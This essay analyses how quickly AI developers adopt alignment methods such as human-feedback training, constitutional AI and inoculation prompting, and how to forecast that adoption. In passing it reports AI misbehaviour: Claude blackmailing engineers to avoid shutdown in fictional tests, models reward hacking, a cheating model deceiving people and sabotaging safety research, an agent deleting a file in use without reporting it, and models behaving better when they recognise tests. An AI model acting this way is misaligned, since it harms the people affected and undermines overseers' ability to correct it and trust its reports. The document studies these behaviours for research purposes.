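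ChatGPT came out two days after davinci-003 and showed rivals how useful the training was. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Meta followed with Llama 2 in July, and Google's report on Gemini described the same kind of training in December. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count as the three leading developers, the lag from publication to the recommended end event was 78 months. Measured from the first test on a language model, in September 2019, the lag was 51 months.

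Even this spread came partly from inventors using their own method. Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jan Leike and Shane Legg all worked on the 2017 paper. Amodei and Brown later co-founded Anthropic, Leike was working on alignment at OpenAI when it released InstructGPT, and Legg is a co-founder of DeepMind, now part of Google. Each of the three companies therefore had at least one advocate who had known the method from the beginning, which most outside researchers do not have.

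By November 2025 the technique was "well-established" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*), although human ratings can be inconsistent or mistaken. It also covered less than its wide use suggests. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), nearly all the safety training for Claude 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. In fictional tests where Claude did act on its own, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic concluded that this gap in the training was the main cause. Dating the technique's adoption to 2023 would not reveal the problem, because few people were using Claude as an autonomous agent then.

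### Inoculation prompting, from October 2025

Companies train models to write code by rewarding them for programs that pass automatic tests. A model can earn the reward by cheating, which is called reward hacking. For example, it can write a program that only returns the answer the test expects. Developers can write better tests, but it is hard to block every trick.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed the training instructions rather than the tests. During training they told the model to cheat, for example by asking for code that passes the test it has been shown but fails on anything else. They left this instruction out when they used the model afterwards. The model had learned to cheat when asked, so it cheated less without the instruction.

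In one experiment, they trained a small open model only on cheating solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, probably because it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. They found similar effects for flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

The usual explanation is that a model has nothing to learn from an answer it would already have given. *Anatomy of Post-Training* expresses this as a score, which in simplified notation is

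$$A = \log \frac{p_s}{p_0}$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability that the model, before this training, gives a particular answer when the prompt asks it to cheat, and $p_0$ is the probability of the same answer to the ordinary prompt. When $A$ is large, the request accounts for the cheating answer, so training should change the model's general behavior less. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behavior before training generally worked better when used in training.

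Researchers still disagree about why the method works. In *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a member of the project says the original theory, that the model stays obedient because the instructions match what the training rewards, was probably wrong. The member now thinks the prompt leads the model to expect even worse behavior than the training data contain, so the training doesn't strengthen its tendency to cheat.

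The method had known weaknesses when it came out. It could be sensitive to wording. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct reduced flattery, but "respond as if" worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues also write that trainers have to know in advance which behavior they want to prevent, and that the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. They had tested it only on models that learn by imitating examples, although a separate group had tried a similar approach with reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error.

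In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, prompts that strictly forbade cheating increased the deception and sabotage, while prompts that allowed cheating greatly reduced them. Anthropic said it was already using prompts that allow cheating to train Claude, as a safeguard in case some cheating went unnoticed.

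The lag from publication to the first publicly known use was about a month, although Anthropic did not say which model it meant. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) says that the company's risk reports describe using the method for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and for Claude Mythos Preview. The lag from October to the release of Opus 4.6 was four months. The delay inside Anthropic was probably longer, because its staff would have seen the results before October. Two of the October paper's authors worked there, and the research came from the company's fellowship program.

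Inoculation prompting is easier to try than most methods, because engineers only have to change some text in the training prompts, but no rival is known to have adopted it in the 14 months since publication. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a finding that it gives only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning, so a rival could reasonably hold back.

Researchers have produced at least six variants of inoculation prompting. One replaces the prompt with extra weights, another uses an invented word that the model has learned to associate with the bad behavior, and a third generates answers under a strict prompt but trains the model on them under a permissive one. If Google adopted the third, forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether a second developer had adopted inoculation prompting.

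### Inventors and outsiders

Funders usually pay for work outside the frontier developers, so it matters who invented each method. OpenAI developed the instruction hierarchy and deliberative alignment, and Anthropic developed constitutional AI, its classifiers and the interpretability audits. These five methods took zero to six months to reach a released model, with a median of three. A company that invents a method already has engineers who understand it and has tested it on its own models. It may also have paid for the research because it intended to use the result.

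Only direct preference optimization came from outside the AI developers. Three of its inventors were students at Stanford, and a company used it in a model about seven months after publication. That speed is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how fast developers will adopt methods that burden them, because this one mostly saves them trouble. Inoculation prompting came partly from outside, since people from Redwood Research and a training program for young researchers worked on it with Anthropic staff.

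Outsiders may do better if they work with a developer from the start. *Inoculation Prompting* came from such a collaboration and was adopted quickly, but we can't tell from one case whether the collaboration was the cause, because Anthropic may have chosen to support work it already found promising.

Methods seem to spread to rival developers much more slowly. Of the eight methods that reached a released model, three have a documented second developer, which took 69 months for human feedback, 12 for constitutional AI and about 11 for direct preference optimization. Counting constitutional AI is questionable, because Google says in its Gemini report only that the method loosely inspired how it produced some safety data. The other five have gone between 14 and 31 months without a known second developer.

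How quickly developers adopted constitutional classifiers depends on how broadly one defines the method. Bengio and colleagues report that by November 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened the safeguards on new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The new protections included real-time monitoring. If any such monitoring counts, three leading developers had it in place within ten months of Anthropic's paper on constitutional classifiers. But companies were filtering dangerous requests long before then, so adoption of the broader category shouldn't be measured from the paper's publication date.

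### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it will test for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. The spread of these frameworks shows how quickly AI companies copy an organizational practice, though a framework isn't an alignment method. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, so the third leading developer to publish one did so eight months after the first.

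That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Bengio and colleagues count at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025. The number more than doubled that year, probably in large part because of the promise and its deadline. A framework also takes little work to write, and unlike a training technique it is public, so anyone can check which companies have one.

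The contents of companies' frontier safety frameworks vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and some later versions are weaker than earlier ones.

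Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They assessed what the documents promise, which may differ from what the companies do. Still, a forecaster who correctly predicted that 12 companies would have frameworks by late 2025 could easily have misjudged how much protection the frameworks provided.

The law may now make frameworks harder to abandon. Companies can comply with part of the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework, and California requires large developers to publish one. California can also fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. It is unclear what counts as a violation.

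### How quickly companies copy capabilities

Reasoning models give the clearest comparison. OpenAI released its first, a preview of o1, in September 2024. Google had an experimental one by December, and Anthropic released one in February 2025, around the same time as several other companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that some of the later companies used several times less computing power for training than OpenAI had. In biology, a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

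Epoch AI suggests that such knowledge spreads as researchers gossip and change jobs, and that rivals become more willing to spend money on reproducing a breakthrough once they know it is possible. Even with a complete recipe, a rival would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

The table measures the time from the first leading developer's adoption to the third's, because o1 had no earlier paper to measure from.

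| Method or practice | First leading developer | Third leading developer | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | February 2025 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | September 2023 | May 2024 | 8 |
| Training on human feedback | November 2022 | December 2023 | 13 |
| Constitutional AI | March 2023 | none known | 44+ |
| Instruction hierarchy | July 2024 | none known | 28+ |
| Constitutional classifiers | May 2025 | none known | 18+ |

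The human-feedback row uses the strict date of first deployment. Counting from January 2022 would give 23 months.

The last three rows exaggerate the contrast. "Reasoning models" is a broad category, and companies advertise that their models belong to it. The instruction hierarchy is one published method, so the table omits rivals that teach their models to rank instructions in some other way. Under Claude's constitution, for instance, the model should trust Anthropic more than business customers, and business customers more than users. Customers can also see that a reasoning model solves harder problems, but they would rarely notice that a model has become better at ignoring hidden commands.

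Capability methods can also take years to be adopted. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method published in 2019. Researchers had tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major problem, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important as models grew, and Google's PaLM used it in 2022. Josephson's team estimates that most of the largest advances in algorithms showed little or no benefit until someone tried them with a lot of computing power.

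The same could happen to an alignment method that addresses a failure seen only in very capable models. Outside researchers, who mostly work with small models, may find that it has no effect. Developers may ignore it for years and then suddenly need it. In that case, the adoption lag would depend mainly on when the problem appears.

### What the dates leave out

OpenAI or Anthropic was the first company to use seven of the eight methods that reached a released model. Both have large alignment teams, but they also publish a lot about how they train their models. A company that publishes less would look like a slow adopter even if it adopted methods quickly. The record is therefore mostly evidence about these two companies, and the long waits for a second developer may be partly due to other developers not reporting which methods they use.

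Companies also publish methods after they have started using them. OpenAI described deliberative alignment 15 days after the full release of o1, which it had trained with the method. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues explained how Anthropic had been improving its models since Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. One technique is to train the model on synthetic documents about its constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. In an experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail in the fictional tests from 65 to 19 percent. If Anthropic used this technique in Opus 4.5, the technique's public lag is about minus six months. A funder whose method is public but still unused should leave such cases out of the sample.

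A method can also be officially in use but badly implemented. Many safety researchers want developers not to grade a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) during training, because a model that loses points for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the grading process in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same error had gone unnoticed in two earlier models, and a separate, smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6.

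Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable check would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It also praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors and notes that the company wasn't relying heavily on the written reasoning in its safety case. The problem kept coming up. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, has sections on further exposure of the reasoning to grading and on a production run that trained directly on misaligned behavior. Other developers may make similar mistakes and not report them. A table of adoption dates would list Anthropic as having fully adopted the practice despite these errors.

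Most of the methods that spread also made the product better or cheaper to build. InstructGPT was more pleasant to use, constitutional AI reduced the need for human labels, and direct preference optimization simplified training. Constitutional classifiers are the best counterexample. In Anthropic's tests, they added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic deployed them anyway because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a level of danger at which its own safety framework required stronger protection. There is no comparable case of a costly method that came from outside the company.

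We also cannot estimate from these eleven methods what share of alignment methods developers ever adopt. Eight reached a released model, but all eleven, like the older safety technologies, are on the list mostly because they became well known. Some methods also should not be adopted. Bengio and colleagues describe techniques for making a downloadable model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but other researchers have reversed the unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. A funder should not be worried by a developer that ignored those techniques.

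### Cheating rates in December 2026

Measuring how models behave would be more convenient than finding out who uses which method. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which measures several kinds of bad behavior. Its test of reward hacking covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

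| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. Among the tested models that people can use today, the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest.

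These cheating rates don't measure the uptake of any particular method. Anthropic is the only company known to use inoculation prompting, yet OpenAI's best model cheated less than Anthropic's. OpenAI may use the method without saying so, or it may have reduced cheating with better tests and graders, which are improvements to ordinary training that no adoption table would list. The rates for Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it trained them with different methods or whether the same methods worked better on some models.

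The ranking also changes with the tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five models that had attempted cybersecurity exercises. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8 percent. All three OpenAI models had higher rates than both Claude models, the reverse of the order at the top of Gray Swan's table. The institute tested older models on different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but a forecaster who inferred adoption from cheating rates would have ranked Anthropic ahead in July and OpenAI ahead in December.

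CyberScoop reports that the institute found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and that its researchers attribute the differences to training and alignment techniques. If they are right, the choice of methods matters a great deal, but cheating rates don't show which methods a company chose. A low rate may also be misleading, because a model that recognizes tests, as Mythos Preview apparently often did, may behave better during them than in actual use.

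## Making, testing and using a forecast

Suppose a university group publishes a training method that makes AI models less likely to behave better during tests than in ordinary use. The method increases the computing power needed for training by 5 percent, has no commercial benefit, and is not required by law. Combining the historical lags with the AI record gives about a 9 percent chance that three leading developers will document their use of the method within three years. That figure depends heavily on judgments that another forecaster could make differently.

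### Wording the question

If the paper comes out on February 1, 2027, the question could be:

> By January 31, 2030, will OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have stated publicly that they used this method to train a main model they have released?

Naming the companies in the forecast avoids an argument in 2030 about which ones are leading, though one of them may have fallen behind by then. A system card, research paper or company blog post would count as evidence of adoption, but a leak would not. The forecaster should also write down which step of the method a variant must keep to count as the same method, and ask someone with no stake in the answer to settle disputes.

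Companies may use the method without saying so. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers' average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and a different set of companies, but all three companies in the question scored lower, OpenAI by 14 points, Google by 6 and Anthropic by 5. A standard disclosure form would help. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" on which developers of downloadable models would tick the kinds of alignment training they used. Its boxes cover broad families such as human feedback and "safety-specific tuning", so a new method would need its own box.

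Companies can also change the documents that a question relies on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category during the year, and the question never got an answer.

Adoption can also reverse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near certain danger thresholds. The question above counts a method as adopted even if a company used it once and then abandoned it, so forecasters should also ask whether each company's newest model still uses it.

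### The estimate from history

The probability formula has three inputs: the share of technologies ever adopted ($\pi$), the median lag ($m$) and the spread ($\sigma$). With $\pi = 0.7$ and $\sigma = 0.9$, the unadjusted median of 15 years gave a 3 percent chance of adoption within three years, and the staged median of 2.9 years gave 36 percent. If everything happened ten times as fast, the unadjusted median would fall to 1.5 years and the chance would be 55 percent.

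The staged median is the easiest to defend. A median of 15 years requires assuming that AI companies take as long as railways did to redesign their products, and a median of 1.5 years requires assuming that executives decide ten times as fast as they used to.

However, a share of 0.7 is too high for this method. Smoke alarms, HTTPS and address randomization reached a majority without a national law, but all three protected the adopter's own household or customers. The case table has no example of a technology that reached a majority without legal pressure when it cost its adopters money and mainly protected other people.

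The cost itself is not prohibitive. On a training run costing $1 billion, 5 percent is $50 million, and Anthropic accepted a 24 percent increase in running costs for its constitutional classifiers. But Anthropic's safety framework required stronger protection in that case. The company also could have used the extra computing power to make the model more capable.

A share of 0.4 seems more reasonable, though it is a judgment. It gives

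$$0.4 \times \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 3 - \ln 2.9}{0.9}\right) = 0.4 \times 0.515 \approx 0.21$$

The next table changes one input at a time from this starting point.

| Input | Lower value | Chance within 3 years | Higher value | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median lag (2.9 years) | 1.5 years | 31% | 15 years | 1% |
| Ever-adopted share (0.4) | 0.2 | 10% | 0.7 | 36% |
| Spread (0.9) | 0.5 | 21% | 1.3 | 20% |

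The median affects this three-year forecast most, followed closely by the ever-adopted share. The spread has little effect because it mainly matters for dates far from the median, and the median is now almost exactly three years. When the median was 15 years, the spread had the largest effect on the three-year forecast.

The forecast could also start from a median of 18.5 years, the figure for the ten finished cases in the table, instead of 15. Shrinking that in the same proportion as before gives a median of 3.6 years and lowers the chance to 17 percent. Assuming that AI companies and governments make decisions no faster than in the past has a larger effect, raising the median to 4.9 years and lowering the chance to 12 percent. Better information about how companies decide would therefore improve the forecast more than better dates for old inventions.

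### Weighing history against the AI record

Four of the eleven alignment methods with known dates have been public for at least three years: human feedback, debate, constitutional AI and direct preference optimization. None reached documented use by all three named companies within three years of publication. The chance of a method doing so could still be above zero, and there are two standard ways to correct the estimate. Adding half a success and half a failure gives 0.5/5, or 10 percent. Adding one success and one failure gives 1/6, or 17 percent.

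Most of those methods made products better or cheaper, and most came from inside the companies that first used them. The invented method has neither advantage, so 5 percent, half the earlier estimate, is fairer. Halving it is another judgment, because no costly method from an outside group has an adoption record to check it against.

The historical estimate covers all use of a method, but the AI record counts only documented use, so the historical estimate has to be adjusted before the two can be compared. If there is an 80 percent chance that all three companies would disclose the method after adopting it, the historical estimate falls from 21 to about 17 percent.

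The AI record deserves more weight because it involves the right companies and the decisions they actually make about training. But it has only four cases, and human feedback was slow partly because there was no product to put it in. History offers more cases, but its estimate depends on compression factors that nobody has measured. Giving the AI record two thirds of the weight produces

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 17\% + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 5\% \approx 9\%$$

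Reversing the weights would give 13 percent. The chance that all three companies use the method, whether or not they say so, is about 11 percent (9 percent divided by 0.8). A funder needs this figure, but someone scoring the forecast needs the 9 percent figure.

### A method that also improves the product

Suppose the same group's method also makes the model better at long tasks that customers pay for. The original share of 0.7 is then reasonable, and companies will probably decide faster. Halving the decision time shortens the staged median to 1.9 years and raises the historical estimate to 49 percent, or 39 percent after allowing for disclosure.

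The AI record is less encouraging. Human feedback, constitutional AI and direct preference optimization all improved products or made them cheaper to build, but they missed the three-year mark. Reasoning models spread to three leading developers within five months of the first release, though there was no earlier paper to measure from. Counting them as a success gives one success out of four, or 30 percent after adding half a success and half a failure.

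With the same weights, the forecast is 33 percent for documented use and 41 percent for any use. The gap could be wider, because a company has more reason to keep quiet about a method that gives it a commercial advantage.

### Use by every frontier developer

The safety index provides a ready-made list of nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that view, so other graders might be more generous. The differences between the companies still matter for a forecast of universal adoption.

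If the first three companies adopted the costly method and each of the other six then had an independent 50 percent chance of following, the chance of all six following would be 1 in 64. Companies copy one another, so the true figure is probably higher, but the overall chance that all nine adopt the method is still likely to be below 1 percent. For the method that improves the product, if each of the six has an 80 percent chance of following, the chance that all six do is $0.8^6$, or 26 percent. Multiplying this by 33 percent gives an overall chance of about 9 percent.

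Even these figures may be too high for a question that requires documents. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the index penalizes open models, whose business users decide how to train them further and which safety controls to add. On that view, Mistral's default practices are a poor guide to the protection its customers have.

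### After a year without adoption

On February 1, 2028, the three companies have not all adopted the costly method. The formula for a method that is already public updates the historical estimate. The chance of adoption in the first year was 4.7 percent, so the chance of adoption in the remaining two is

$$\frac{0.206 - 0.047}{1 - 0.047} \approx 0.17$$

The estimate falls only from 21 to 17 percent because hardly anyone would have expected all three companies to adopt the method within a year. If the forecaster moves the deadline back to allow three more years, the estimate is 22 percent, slightly higher than at the start. The two estimates are for different deadlines, and replacing the 17 percent with the 22 percent would make a disappointing year look like progress.

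A more informative check is whether any of the three companies has released a model that uses the method. Seven of the eight alignment methods that reached a released model did so within seven months of publication, so a year with no adopter is a bad sign.

Bayes' rule shows how bad. Suppose that if all three companies are going to adopt the method by 2030, there is an 85 percent chance that at least one does so in the first year. If they are not, the chance is 30 percent. Starting from 9 percent, a year with no adopter gives

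$$\frac{0.09 \times 0.15}{0.09 \times 0.15 + 0.91 \times 0.70} \approx 0.02$$

If one company has adopted the method, the same calculation gives 22 percent. The 85 and 30 percent figures are assumptions, and a forecaster should write such numbers down at the start, before there is any temptation to fit them to the news.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

A single outcome can't show whether 9 percent was a good forecast. The usual measure for a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and its outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

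$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they believe. The table shows how the forecasts above score against invented outcomes.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly method: at least one of the three within a year | 35% | yes | 0.42 |
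| Costly method: all three within three years | 9% | no | 0.01 |
| Costly method: all nine within three years | 1% | no | 0.00 |
| Product-improving method: all three within three years | 33% | yes | 0.45 |
| Product-improving method: all nine within three years | 9% | no | 0.01 |

The average score is 0.18. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, and predicting no adoption every time would have scored 0.40. Predicting no adoption could easily have scored best if the outcomes had been different, so every comparison should include it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in a large tournament that began in 2022 failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate, so a funder should ask several people for each probability.

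Five questions about two methods are too few to judge a forecaster. Suppose one forecaster always says 3 percent, another always says 36 percent, and the second is right. It would take about 34 independent questions to distinguish the difference in their scores from luck (by two standard errors). Telling 3 percent from a true 9 percent would take about 360, and researchers have produced far fewer well-known alignment methods than that. Scoring can therefore show within a few years that a compression factor is badly wrong, but it can't settle smaller disagreements.

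Real tournaments have the same problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals finished slightly ahead after a whole season, but chance alone could explain a much larger lead.

Some questions will also go unscored. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress in 2019, and 69 of them had a clear answer by June 2023. Some of the others were not yet due, since a few ran for more than six years. Anyone who wants to learn from the scores should include questions with short deadlines, such as first use within a year.

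### Whether AI forecasts run too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated the speed of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

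Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Revenue also exceeded most expectations. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

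One explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and forecasters weren't sure that the faster trend would last. Todd often settled on a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Some forecasts were too fast or accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later about 75 percent. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

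These results don't justify raising every adoption forecast. The clearest misses in Todd's review concern what AI can do and, in the superforecasters' case, how much customers pay for it. Todd's own revenue forecast may turn out to be too high. Some safety methods require a company to give something up for other people's benefit, and forecasts of that kind of change have often been too high. In the survey that Epoch AI describes, the median forecaster predicted that AI companies' revenue would reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The same forecasters expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did.

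Climate technology is a closer comparison. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7 percent to what AI went on to achieve on four measures, but they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Their median forecast was 0.32 million tons and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. Air capture costs its owner money and mostly benefits everyone else, as the invented method would. It is only one example, and it needs large new plants that an AI developer wouldn't have to build, so it doesn't justify a specific correction, but it does suggest leaving the adoption forecast unchanged.

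The correction should be made to the deadline. If the dangerous systems arrive in two years instead of three, the historical estimate for the costly method falls from 21 to 14 percent, even though the method and the companies haven't changed.

### Errors and their direction

Before using a forecast, it helps to check for the common errors and ask which way each one pushes the result.

| Error | Effect on the forecast chance of timely adoption |
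|---|---|
| Collecting only technologies that caught on | too high |
| Dropping cases in which adoption is unfinished | too high |
| Starting the clock at the version that finally succeeded | too high |
| Applying the record of companies' own methods to an outsider's | too high |
| Removing the same delay twice when adjusting for AI's speed | too high |
| Keeping a deadline from before AI progress sped up | too high |
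| Counting unfinished cases both as slow and as failures | too low |
| Leaving in delays that AI developers don't face, such as refitting rail cars | too low |
| Treating undisclosed use as no use | too low |
| Defining the method too broadly | too high |
| Defining the method too narrowly | too low |

More of these errors raise the forecast than lower it, but the number of rows doesn't show how large the errors are. Leaving the median at 15 years lowers the chance for the costly method from 21 to 1 percent, which could outweigh several errors in the other direction.

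### Comparing two research agendas

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on importance and tractability, and ranked them by the product of the two. The formula has no separate term for whether anyone would use the results. Some respondents may have had that in mind when they judged importance, but others may not have. A funder can include it explicitly:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{success}) \times P(\text{timely uptake}) \times \text{benefit}$$

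Suppose one research agenda aims to produce the costly method and another aims to produce the method that improves the product. The two agendas cost the same, each has a 30 percent chance of producing a working method, and the dangerous systems will arrive three years after publication. If all three companies used it, the costly method would do two and a half times as much good as the other.

| | Costly method | Product-improving method |
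|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 30% |
| Benefit if in use | 100 | 40 |
| Value without considering uptake | 30 | 12 |
| Chance of use within three years | 11% | 41% |
| Value including uptake | 3.3 | 4.9 |

Accounting for uptake reverses the ranking because the product-improving method is 3.7 times as likely to be in use, which outweighs its smaller benefit. The ranking would change back if that ratio fell below 2.5. The historical estimates alone are 21 percent for the costly method and 49 percent for the product-improving one, a ratio of about 2.3, so the costly method would rank narrowly ahead. The ratio from the AI record alone is six. The product-improving method therefore ranks first unless the forecaster puts nearly nine tenths of the weight on history.

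A distant deadline also helps the costly method. With decades available, the chances of adoption estimated from history would approach the shares of technologies that were ever adopted, 0.4 for the costly method and 0.7 for the product-improving one, a ratio of 1.75. A funder who expects dangerous systems soon should therefore give more weight to ease of adoption than one who expects them in 30 years. If the benefit depends on all nine developers adopting the method, the product-improving method's lead grows, since its chance is about 9 percent and the costly method's is below 1 percent.

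The funder can also try to increase the chance of uptake. Raising it from 11 to 17 percent for the costly method would be enough to put that agenda ahead, before counting the expense of raising it. The funder might pay engineers to test the method on a developer's own training code, or pay for research to reduce its 5 percent cost.

Estimating how much such a grant would help is harder than estimating the original chance, because it requires two forecasts, one for if the funder pays and one for if it doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A funder with many methods to support could choose at random which ones get engineering help, then compare their uptake with that of the others. With only a dozen methods, though, a difference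 of six percentage points would be too small to detect.
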